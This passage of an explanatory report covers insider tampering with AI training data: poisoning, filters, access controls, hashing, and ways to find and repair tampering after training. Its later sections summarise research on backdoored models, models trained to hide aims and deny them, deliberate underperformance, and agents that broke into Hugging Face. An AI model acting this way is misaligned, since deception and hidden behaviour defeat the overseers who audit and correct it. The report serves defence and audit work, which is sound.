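Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly right, because a supplier can receive a lot of spam and still remove most of it before delivery. The story doesn't establish how much spam reached Google. A customer can find out how much it receives by checking a sample of each delivery and asking how many items the supplier rejected.

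Scale's supervisors were advised to look for machine-written answers with a detector called ZeroGPT. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that detectors missed about 26% of AI-written passages that imitated scientific writing, although they were more reliable on human-written text. Detectors also don't test whether a statement is true, so reviewers still need to check the facts.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a trade in worker accounts, mostly for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns more. Some owners sell their accounts, and others let someone in a poorer country do the work and split the pay. One worker in Kenya told a reporter that he used a Canadian account and gave its owner half the money.

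Some of these claims are hard to verify. One man who offered to open accounts said he obtained ten a day, and another seller took $100 from a reporter, asked for $50 more and never delivered an account. But other people sent screenshots of work on accounts registered abroad. Outlier's checks seem to catch some of these accounts. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts, and a genuine Outlier worker in Germany said the company had begun banning many more people.

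Outlier didn't directly say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

The people in these reports wanted wages, and neither report gives evidence that anyone set out to corrupt a model. But shared and duplicate accounts can also weaken the other checks. When several people share an account, its accuracy score averages their work, so a careful worker can mask a dishonest one. Labellers who appear to agree may be the same person if one person runs several accounts. On a specialist project with 100 accounts, someone who controlled 40 would have at least two of the three votes on about 35% of items. Suppliers can reduce both risks by checking identity at sign-up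 and again during the work, and by looking for accounts that share payment details.

### What a filter lets through, and what it throws away

An automated filter can examine every document, which no team of reviewers could do, but even a very accurate one lets some poison through. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a hypothetical model that has 5 trillion parameters and trains on 100 trillion tokens. They start from the same 250 documents and assume an average length of 1,150 tokens, or about 287,000 tokens in total. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, about 287 million poisoned tokens would have to go into the filter for 287,000 to reach training, which is only 0.00029% of the training text. If the filter catches 99%, about 29 million tokens would be enough.

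Banerjee and Aarne conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy. By the same figures, though, the filter raises the number of poisoned documents required from 250 to 250,000, and an outsider would find it much harder to get that many collected. The filter doesn't help against an insider who can add documents after filtering.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times as large as any in the experiment. It also assumes the same catch rate for all poisoned text, although similar documents will often pass or fail together. Finally, it assumes that the filter never discards a harmless document. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that real filters discard a lot of harmless text, and that even fairly good ones would make the model less capable.

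They don't estimate how much good data would be lost, but an example shows the scale. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens contains about 87 billion documents if they average 1,150 tokens each. If the filter wrongly rejects 0.1% of the good ones, the developer loses about 87 million documents, or 100 billion tokens. It could probably tolerate that loss if it were spread evenly across subjects, but not if it fell mainly on one, such as medicine. At a 10% false alarm rate, the developer would lose 10 trillion tokens.

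Most rejected documents are false alarms. In the 0.1% example, the filter rejects about 350 good documents for every poisoned one. Poisoned documents are still much easier to find among the rejected documents than in the finished dataset. A reviewer who recognised every poisoned document would need to read about 1,050 rejected documents for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about a billion accepted documents. Developers should therefore keep a sample of what their filters reject and have someone read it. A cluster of similar rejected documents from one source would be a reason to search the accepted text for more like them.

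Some poisoned data contains little that a filter can detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe a study, *Phantom Transfer*, in which a language model failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of data, so developers have to rely on records of where the data came from and on tests of the finished model. Developers still need to check fluently written false statements, such as a wrong treaty date, against a reference work.

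Banerjee and Aarne also recommend canary testing, which means giving the filter known bad samples to see whether it still catches them. This can reveal that someone has weakened or replaced the filter. A sensible test size is 3,000 varied samples, because if the filter catches them all, the developer can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of poison of the same kinds. The developer should repeat the test after every change to the filter, add new kinds of sample as researchers describe them, and run the test on a separate copy so that the samples cannot end up in the training data.

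## How can a developer limit what one person can change?

A developer can largely limit what one person can change by following two rules. Staff should be able to edit only the data their jobs require, and someone else should check each change before it takes effect. Hashes, signatures and write-once storage can then protect the approved version from later changes. They can't show that its contents are true, so the review has to come first.

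### Fewer people with access

Under a policy of least privilege, each account can open and edit only what its owner needs for current work. For instance, a labeller can change the items assigned to her but not the guideline or the answer key. Temporary permissions expire automatically.

Suppose that 400 people can edit a company's example answers but only 30 need to (invented figures). If thieves have a 0.1% chance of taking over any one account in a year, their chance of taking over at least one of the 400 is about 33% (1 − 0.999^400). With 30 accounts, it is about 3%. Cutting access also leaves fewer employees who could misuse it, but the remaining 30 still could, so their changes still need someone else's approval.

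The main drawback of restricting access is that people get less done while they wait for permission, so managers are tempted to give everyone broad access. Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan for controlling access to its models' parameters. An employee would need a stated reason, a hardware security device and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. A developer could use the same procedure for a file of example answers.

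### The accounts of lax access at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had worried for years about how much information was open to everyone in the company. According to the story, which NDTV carried in November 2026, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Three people said employees often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing new models, and that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed those tools for security problems.

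OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and outside attackers, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said the shared repository doesn't contain model parameters. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, and another person said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

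These accounts are mostly about who could read OpenAI's code. They don't show that anyone could change training data without approval, so an auditor would need to ask about that separately. Broad read access can also help an outsider. The security company Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

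In a post of 2 November, OpenAI said that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would help its teams test its defences. Such a test could include using an ordinary staff account to try to change a harmless record in a dataset. OpenAI would then learn whether its controls stop the change and how long its staff take to notice.

### Approval by somebody else

In a two-person system, a proposed change waits in a holding area until another authorised person approves it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and updates to the filters.

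A reviewer who recognises only 30% of false edits can still be useful. A single false edit has a 70% chance of getting past her, but the chance that ten separate ones all do is only 2.8% (0.7^10). The developer gets the full benefit only if it responds to the first false edit she catches by checking that person's other submissions.

Nobody can approve a million synthetic examples one at a time, so the software can show the approver how many rows a bulk change adds, alters and removes, along with a sample of each. The software should choose the sample, because the person submitting the change might leave out the false rows.

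The approver also has to be independent of the person who wrote the change, because two colleagues who always approve each other's work provide little protection. Suppose instead that the software picks an approver at random from ten people, one of whom is an accomplice. The chance that a false change goes to the accomplice is 10%, and the chance that five false changes all do is 1 in 100,000. Anyone who can grant permissions should be unable to edit or approve data, since she could otherwise give herself both roles.

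An engineer who has one AI agent prepare a dataset and another approve it still controls both steps. The developer should therefore treat an agent's approval as that of the person who directs it.

Separating duties is harder for specialist data. If only two people at a company can judge an answer about a rare disease, the developer may have to pay an outside expert or accept a delay. The developer also needs an emergency procedure for urgent corrections. It can require two people to authorise the change and a third to review it the next day, which is safer than letting a senior employee skip the review. xAI said that an employee who changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 had bypassed its review process.

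### Records and storage that nobody can rewrite

A provenance record makes the damage from a false entry easier to trace, though it doesn't block the entry or show that an entry is true. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable source address and the time of collection, then logging every filter and alteration. Synthetic data also needs a record of how a model generated it. With these records, an investigator who finds one false answer can pull out everything else from the same account, import or source.

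The records need fairly little storage. At an assumed 200 bytes each, records for Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated pages would take up about 1.9 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Logging the training process is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the parameters, the data batch and other details at every step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

Write-once storage lets people add files but not change or delete them for a set period. Correcting a record creates a new version and keeps the old one. This prevents an insider from changing an approved dataset or erasing their own entry from the log. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in separate places and regularly checking the hashes of each, to protect against an administrator who destroys a whole storage system.

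Training software should accept only datasets on an approved list, because protecting a file doesn't help if the software reads a different one. Keeping every version of a dataset takes up space and can conflict with a legal duty to delete someone's personal data. A developer can encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the records.

### What a hash can and can't catch

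Suppose a team prepares a file of 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, one of which correctly dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494. On Monday the team hands the file to the engineers who will train the model. Software computes a hash of the whole file, and the release manager signs a statement containing the hash, the version number and the names of the reviewers.

On Wednesday an engineer changes 1494 to 1499. The file still has the same number of rows and characters, so a check of its size would not detect the change. On Friday the training software computes the file's hash again. The hash no longer matches the signed one, so the software does not start training.

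The mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not which row. The developer can find the row with a hash tree. On Monday the software hashes each row, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash covers the whole file. On Friday an investigator compares the old and new trees from the top, each time following the half whose hash differs. She reaches the altered row after about 17 steps, because halving 100,000 rows 17 times leaves only one.

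The signature protects the hash. Without it, the engineer could replace both the file and its hash so that the two still matched. To sign the new hash, she would need the release manager's private key, a secret number that produces signatures anyone can check with a matching public key. The developer should keep the private key in a system that signs only approved versions and that people who edit the data cannot use.

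Now suppose that a labeller entered 1499 the week before and nobody looked up the date. Monday's hash covers the wrong date, the manager signs the hash, and Friday's check passes.

| When 1499 enters the file | Does Friday's hash match? | What can catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | Yes | A reviewer who looks up the treaty |
| After the review but before the Monday hash | Yes | A hash computed when the review starts, which the software compares with Monday's |
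| After the Monday hash | No | The training software's check |
| After Friday's check, while the software is loading the data | The check has already run | A second check on each block of data as the model receives it |

The signed statement should also include the number of rows the reviewers checked and the sources they checked them against. Otherwise, the engineers may assume a valid signature means that somebody has verified the facts.

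Hashing takes little time. At four bytes a token, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 24 terabytes. A machine that hashes a gigabyte a second would finish in less than seven hours, and a hundred machines would finish in about four minutes. The administrative work is a bigger burden, because correcting one spelling mistake changes the hash and requires a new version with a new signature. Teams can reduce this work by collecting small corrections and releasing them together.

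### Planted items and suppliers

Canary testing checks whether a filter still catches known bad samples. It is a reliable check on the filter's engineers only if someone else chooses the samples and keeps them private, because engineers who knew the samples could make the filter recognise those and little else. The method also takes staff time, and it can't detect whether the filter misses a kind of poison that isn't among the samples.

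Suppliers need the same controls before the data reaches the developer. A supplier can sign a hash of each delivery so that the developer can detect changes made in transit, but this won't detect a false answer that the supplier's own staff entered earlier. The contract should therefore require that a second person at the supplier approve changes and that the developer be allowed to inspect the records. It can also require the supplier to report security incidents promptly and name any subcontractors. These conditions will probably raise the price and exclude some small firms, so a developer may want to reserve the strictest ones for data on high-impact subjects.

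A developer can also overlook the systems its contractors use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, though it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused real-world risk. The problem in this case was what contractors could obtain from the models, but a developer that overlooks these platforms may also fail to consider how contractors could alter the data.

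### Vetting, leaving and grievances

Background checks can turn up a false identity or an undisclosed conflict of interest, but they are poor at predicting who will tamper with data. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 staff intend harm, and vetting flags half of such people and 2% of everyone else. It will flag one of the two and about 40 innocent colleagues. A flag should therefore lead to further questions, and people who pass the vetting should still need approval for their changes.

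*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also says that even the best personnel security can't eliminate the risk, since foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. It suggests that companies report their checks for high-risk roles, the security violations they find and, where privacy law allows, the number of people they flag.

A developer should remove people's access when they no longer need it for their work. A departing engineer may have several accounts, including some at suppliers, along with passwords for automated programs and AI agents that run under her name. If the developer closes only her email account, the rest could keep working. The developer needs a list of everything she can use and a new owner for each program that has to continue. The same applies when someone changes teams, which is easier to forget because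 the person still works there.

Giving staff a way to settle grievances might prevent some attacks. By both sides' accounts, Tian Keyu had a grievance before he disrupted training at ByteDance. A fair hearing might not have stopped him, but it would have cost far less than the lawsuit. Staff also need a confidential way to report blackmail or an approach from a foreign agency, so that they can get help before they comply.

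### Will monitoring stop people from speaking up?

People who fear that their employer is watching them may be less willing to report a problem. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

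Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that investigated how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers' letter describes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

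OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even so, an employee who has noticed a suspicious change to a dataset might read about the case and decide not to report it. That would be a serious loss, because colleagues may spot things the software misses.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs. The systems would look for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI, and for training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. This could catch an edit that no person would have time to examine, but it would also give whoever controls the logs a detailed view of their colleagues' work.

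Reading employees' private messages is much more objectionable than logging their edits to training data. An edit log records changes to company property, and it can clear an honest employee as well as expose a dishonest one. A developer can tell staff what it records, delete logs it no longer needs, and require two people to approve any request to search the logs for a named person. It can also put accusations in writing and let the employee answer them.

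Developers that monitor staff also have to protect people who report problems. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Its policy also covers retaliation. Reporting channels are more credible if some reports go to a person outside management, because a manager may have altered the data.

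### Should filter rules be secret?

An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works will find it harder to write text that passes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping its details confidential and dividing the filter among several teams, so that few people understand all of it. A team that looks for spam, for example, wouldn't know how another looks for hidden messages.

They acknowledge that people who can't see one another's work are less productive and may build worse filters, and that the few who understand the whole system gain a good deal of power. The developer can limit that power by requiring those few people to get approval for their changes too.

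Anthropic removes some details of its protections from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), partly to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees. Sharing it can help employees do their jobs and notice when the company falls short. But withholding details only from the public doesn't protect against an employee who intends harm, so developers should show a filter's specific settings to fewer employees.

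Secrecy also makes research harder. Outsiders can examine Olmo 3's filters and look for sources they wrongly remove, but they can't do this for a closed model. If a secret rule discards good medical pages, the people best able to notice may never learn of it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general method and the measured error rates, and to let outside researchers test the full filter under a confidentiality agreement. Delaney and colleagues propose something similar for insider threats, in which regulators receive the details in a confidential annex.

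### Protecting parameters is a different job

Much of the security work at AI companies protects a model's parameters from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 standard, which aims to make the company's models harder to misuse and their parameters harder to steal. A company could meet such a standard and still let one engineer change the example answers used in training without review.

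The top ten priorities in the agenda by Gekker and colleagues mostly have the same focus. One is a tamper-proof hardware module for parameters. Only one mentions data, and it is about protecting data, code and parameters while computers process them. Another calls for ways to audit AI companies, and such audits could cover training data. Three of the agenda's authors work for a company that sells audits, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

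Hashes make changes much easier to detect in a dataset than in parameters, because a dataset can stay fixed from approval until training begins. Parameters change at every step of training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with until training stops. A developer also needs a separate budget for checking the content of the data, and a named person in charge of that work.

### What the rules require

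Official rules and guidance on insiders leave most of the detail to companies. Delaney and colleagues summarise the European and American rules in the first two rows of the table.

| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it; others must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in another way | Protection against insider threats, including sabotage by models, and a description of all security measures for the European AI Office |
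| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A published plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, which the company must then follow |
| *AI Data Security*, from NSA, CISA and partners (May 2025) | Nobody, because it is advice | Protection of data from insiders as soon as it arrives, with hashes, signatures and a log that people can't rewrite |
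| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) | Nobody, because it is a reference work | Common terms for data poisoning and other attacks |

The guidance from NSA and its partners is the most useful of these for protecting a dataset, but a company can ignore it. The two state laws can penalise a company that breaks its own plan, but they set no minimum standard for the plan's contents. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical advice for every stage of development. A regulator could then ask a company to explain any departure from them.

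### What the companies promise

Anthropic is fairly open about what its protections leave out. Until May 2025, the only insiders its policy explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month, it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders whom a state has compromised. In its February 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

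Even with that exclusion, a company still needs basic controls on data. A contractor who invents answers to finish sooner is not a sophisticated insider, and a second reviewer has a reasonable chance of catching her. But because of the exclusion, customers can't take the standard as a promise that Anthropic could stop an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a higher goal for the whole industry. Once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, even a malicious employee with the most access possible should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. It says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and it describes its own roadmap as public goals, not firm commitments.

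Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. They also cite Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which describes possible protections for internal uses where a model might undermine human control. Both passages set broad aims, and a customer can't tell from them whether one employee can alter a set of example answers.

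Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators roughly how many people have each level of access to their internal models. A regulator could similarly ask how many people can edit each important dataset and knowledge base, and how many of them can do so without anyone else's approval. The second number should be zero, and an auditor can check it by trying to make a harmless, unapproved change from an account that can edit the data. Companies could report these numbers without revealing how their defences work.

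## How can tampering be found and undone after training?

A developer with good records has a reasonable chance of tracing a known false answer to the data that caused it. Finding tampering that nobody has reported is much harder. Repair can be expensive because the most dependable method is to retrain from a version of the model saved before the bad data arrived.

### From a wrong answer to a stage of training

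Suppose a user reports that a chatbot dated the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1499. The investigator first has to reproduce the mistake, using the exact input, the same version of the model, and the same settings for how randomly it chooses words. A single wrong answer may be chance, so she asks the question 100 times. If the model answers 1499 only once, the mistake is probably an ordinary slip, but 60 times would justify further investigation.

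She then repeats the question without the retrieved documents, and again with the previous system prompt. If the wrong year disappears, the error came from a document or the prompt, and the developer can restore the earlier version. If it remains, the model has probably learned it.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To find when the model learned the wrong year, the investigator can measure how likely a checkpoint is to complete a sentence about the treaty with 1494 or with 1499. With 64 checkpoints, she can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes six tests. This assumes the model kept the wrong year after learning it.

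This narrows the search much more in post-training than in pretraining. If the Olmo 3 team had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints during pretraining, there would be about 59 billion tokens between consecutive checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints across the 2.27 million example answers used in post-training, there would be about 22,700 answers between them, which a small team could read.

The error may also appear later in training than the data that caused it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on agents that write commands, a backdoor planted in pretraining became much more visible after post-training on clean data. If the suspect interval contains nothing unusual, the investigator should search earlier ones.

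Banerjee and Aarne point out that training is partly random, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce a run and may struggle to rule out tampering. They want more research on exactly reproducible training runs.

Each step depends on records that somebody kept before the problem came to light.

| Step | Records the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the answer | The full input, retrieved passages, model version and settings |
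| Rule out documents and prompts | Earlier versions of both |
| Find the stage of training | Checkpoints, and the order in which the model received the data |
| Find the examples | The final training files, and what the filters removed |
| Find the batch and account | The provenance record |
| Find out who used the account | Login, device and session records |

According to Forethought's research note, it is likely that frontier companies currently audit their finished models but don't keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data. If so, many investigations would stall when someone tried to find the tampered examples.

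### Finding the examples

The obvious method is to search the training files for passages that mention both the treaty and 1499, and it is surprisingly hard to improve on. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The main alternative is an influence method, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) found that the best-known version requires too much computation to use directly for tracing facts.

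*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied a less compute-intensive influence method to the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model. The method outperformed earlier ones, but BM25 was still better at finding documents that stated the fact in question.

However, the documents that state a fact aren't always the ones that influenced the model. A page might say that the treaty came a year after Vasco da Gama reached India, which implies 1499 without stating it. It makes sense to start with a text search, then use an influence method on the suspect interval. The investigator should also check whether correct pages have disappeared since the previous dataset version.

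To test whether suspicious examples caused the error, the developer can go back to the last good checkpoint and train one copy of the model with the examples and another without them. If only the first copy learns 1499, and repeating the test gives the same result, the examples very probably caused the error.

Text search doesn't help much when the examples don't mention the subject, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The investigator then has to rely on records of which model generated the data. Banerjee and Aarne list as an open problem whether defenders who know what a model does wrong can reliably find the examples responsible. They consider this more tractable than filtering out every kind of poison, because defenders would have a specific behaviour to look for.

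After using the provenance record to trace a bad example to its batch and account, the investigator should copy the rest of the batch and the account's other work before anyone starts making corrections.

### Mistake, sabotage or stolen account?

The account name on a change doesn't establish who made it or why. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which Chinese operatives steal the login details of several pretraining engineers. An investigator who relied on account names would wrongly blame those engineers.

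The account's owner may also have added bad data in good faith, since a well-meaning person can include poisoned data in a training set without realising it (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). If a curator imported a public dataset, the investigator has to find out where it came from before drawing any conclusion about the curator.

| Evidence | Points to a mistake | Points to sabotage | Points to a stolen account |
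|---|---|---|---|
| The source the person used | It gives 1499 | It gives 1494 | The person has no record of the task |
| The account's other work | Varied errors on many subjects | The same false claim, repeated, in otherwise careful work | Edits outside the person's usual job |
| Login records | The usual device and hours | The usual device and hours | An unfamiliar device, or a login while the person was elsewhere |
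| After a correction | The errors stop | The false claim returns | The edits stop when the developer resets the login |

None of this evidence is conclusive. An honest labeller can have the correct source open and still mistype the year, then copy the mistake into later answers. Employees travel and replace their laptops, so an unfamiliar device may have an innocent explanation.

An investigator could easily accuse the wrong person, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 50 clusters of repeated errors is deliberate, and a labeller entered the year 1499 nine times while the correct year was on her screen. If 60% of saboteurs and 1% of honest labellers would leave such evidence, the odds that she did it on purpose rise from 1:49 to 60:49, a probability of about 55%. A company that dismissed everyone in her position would be wrong almost half the time.

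Suppose the logs also show that she tried to delete the entries from the edit history, which 20% of saboteurs and 0.5% of honest labellers would do. The probability rises to about 98%, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. A different kind of evidence is therefore worth looking for before anyone makes an accusation, while more wrong dates from the same afternoon would add little.

Before it has a suspect, the developer should decide how much evidence each response requires. Reasonable suspicion is enough to suspend an account's editing rights, because the suspension is easy to reverse and also stops anyone using a stolen login. Dismissing someone or calling the police should require evidence that rules out a faulty source and a stolen login. The investigator can also mix the suspect's work with that of several colleagues, remove the names, and ask a specialist which errors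 look deliberate. If the specialist can't pick out the suspect's work, the pattern of errors is weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Looking for false beliefs that nobody has reported

An auditor who starts without a reported error doesn't know what to ask, and ordinary factual tests may not help, especially with a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that, with a working backdoor, agree with a user's wrong suggestion nearly every time a trigger is present. Without the trigger, they answer about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was added.

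In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in scoring and to hide this aim, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but the exercise covered only one model with one hidden aim. In another 2025 exercise, questioning the models without seeing inside them wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

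*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

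With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the inside of the model helped less. One meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

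Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in up to 86.6% of investigations of models trained on documents. For models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, the average across all tools was only 22.2%. This harder case is relevant to insider threats because labellers write example conversations.

These rates don't apply directly to a false date, because none of the 14 behaviours was a single false fact, and a labeller who enters 1499 usually can't also train the model to deny it.

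*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find out which subject to ask a model about. The researchers tested 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They gave each model random web text before and after its extra training, and compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They averaged the difference over 10,000 texts and translated it into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When they added the difference to a model's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling the data from its extra training.

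An AI agent with this information and five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Identifying the false claim is much harder, and the first agent gave a detailed and accurate description for only 30% of the models. An auditor could use the method to learn that a model's extra training was about baking, then check the model's baking advice against a reference book.

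This method works mainly when the extra training covers one narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method is therefore unlikely to reveal one false date among millions of varied answers. It may be more useful before the main training run, if a developer trains a small model on a single suspect batch and compares it with the original.

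### Looking for a backdoor

Most research on detecting tampering after training is about backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches from IARPA's programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models for comparison, but the oddities become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

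Trigger inversion is especially hard on language models. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to try. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models a crisis and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to shorten the search for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. The researchers' scanner prompts a model to produce memorised text, using 510 different settings, and picks out recurring phrases. It then tests whether each phrase changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger, such as making its output much less random. The scanner often needs only an approximate match, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger.

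The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had up to 14 billion parameters. This is a strong result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were about 20%, there would be a 5% chance of no false alarms in 13 models.

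Microsoft (2026) says the scanner works less well when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so customers who only rent access can't run it, but they could ask the developer to run it and share the results.

The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may not always happen. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. To detect backdoors, they take a public model that the auditor trusts and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger. The trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two should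 differ most on prompts related to the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. An auditor still has to read the top groups and work out what they have in common.

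An implanted false belief has no trigger, so trigger inversion can't find it. Microsoft's scanner might turn up false documents a model has memorised, and the method of Haselhorst and colleagues might flag questions about the affected subject, but neither team tested its method on a model with a single implanted false fact. For now, an auditor looking for false beliefs will probably learn more by asking the model factual questions about high-impact subjects.

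### Repairing the model

While the developer works on a repair, it can put the correct date in the system prompt or in a document that the chatbot retrieves. This takes hours instead of weeks, but it doesn't remove the false date from the model.

Corrective fine-tuning, which means training the model further on correct examples, is the least expensive way to repair the model itself. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, showed that this can fail with backdoors, which survived the usual kinds of safety training in their experiments. One kind, adversarial training, uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it made the backdoors harder to detect.

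Later results are somewhat more hopeful. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations have detected when such a backdoor is about to act. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Building such a classifier didn't require knowing the trigger, but it detects the backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand. Another technique disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers, but doesn't guarantee their removal.

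Correcting a false belief should be easier, because the developer knows which claim is wrong. *Believe It or Not* showed that training on synthetic documents can implant a false claim deeply. Training on documents that give the correct date could probably reverse the change, but the study didn't test this. Tests of the repaired model should count correct answers as well as wrong ones, because the model may have replaced 1499 with another wrong date, such as 1498.

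A more targeted option is to find the part of the model responsible and switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour, while switching off certain other features suppressed it. A developer therefore has to test how the model behaves after the change, including on ordinary tasks.

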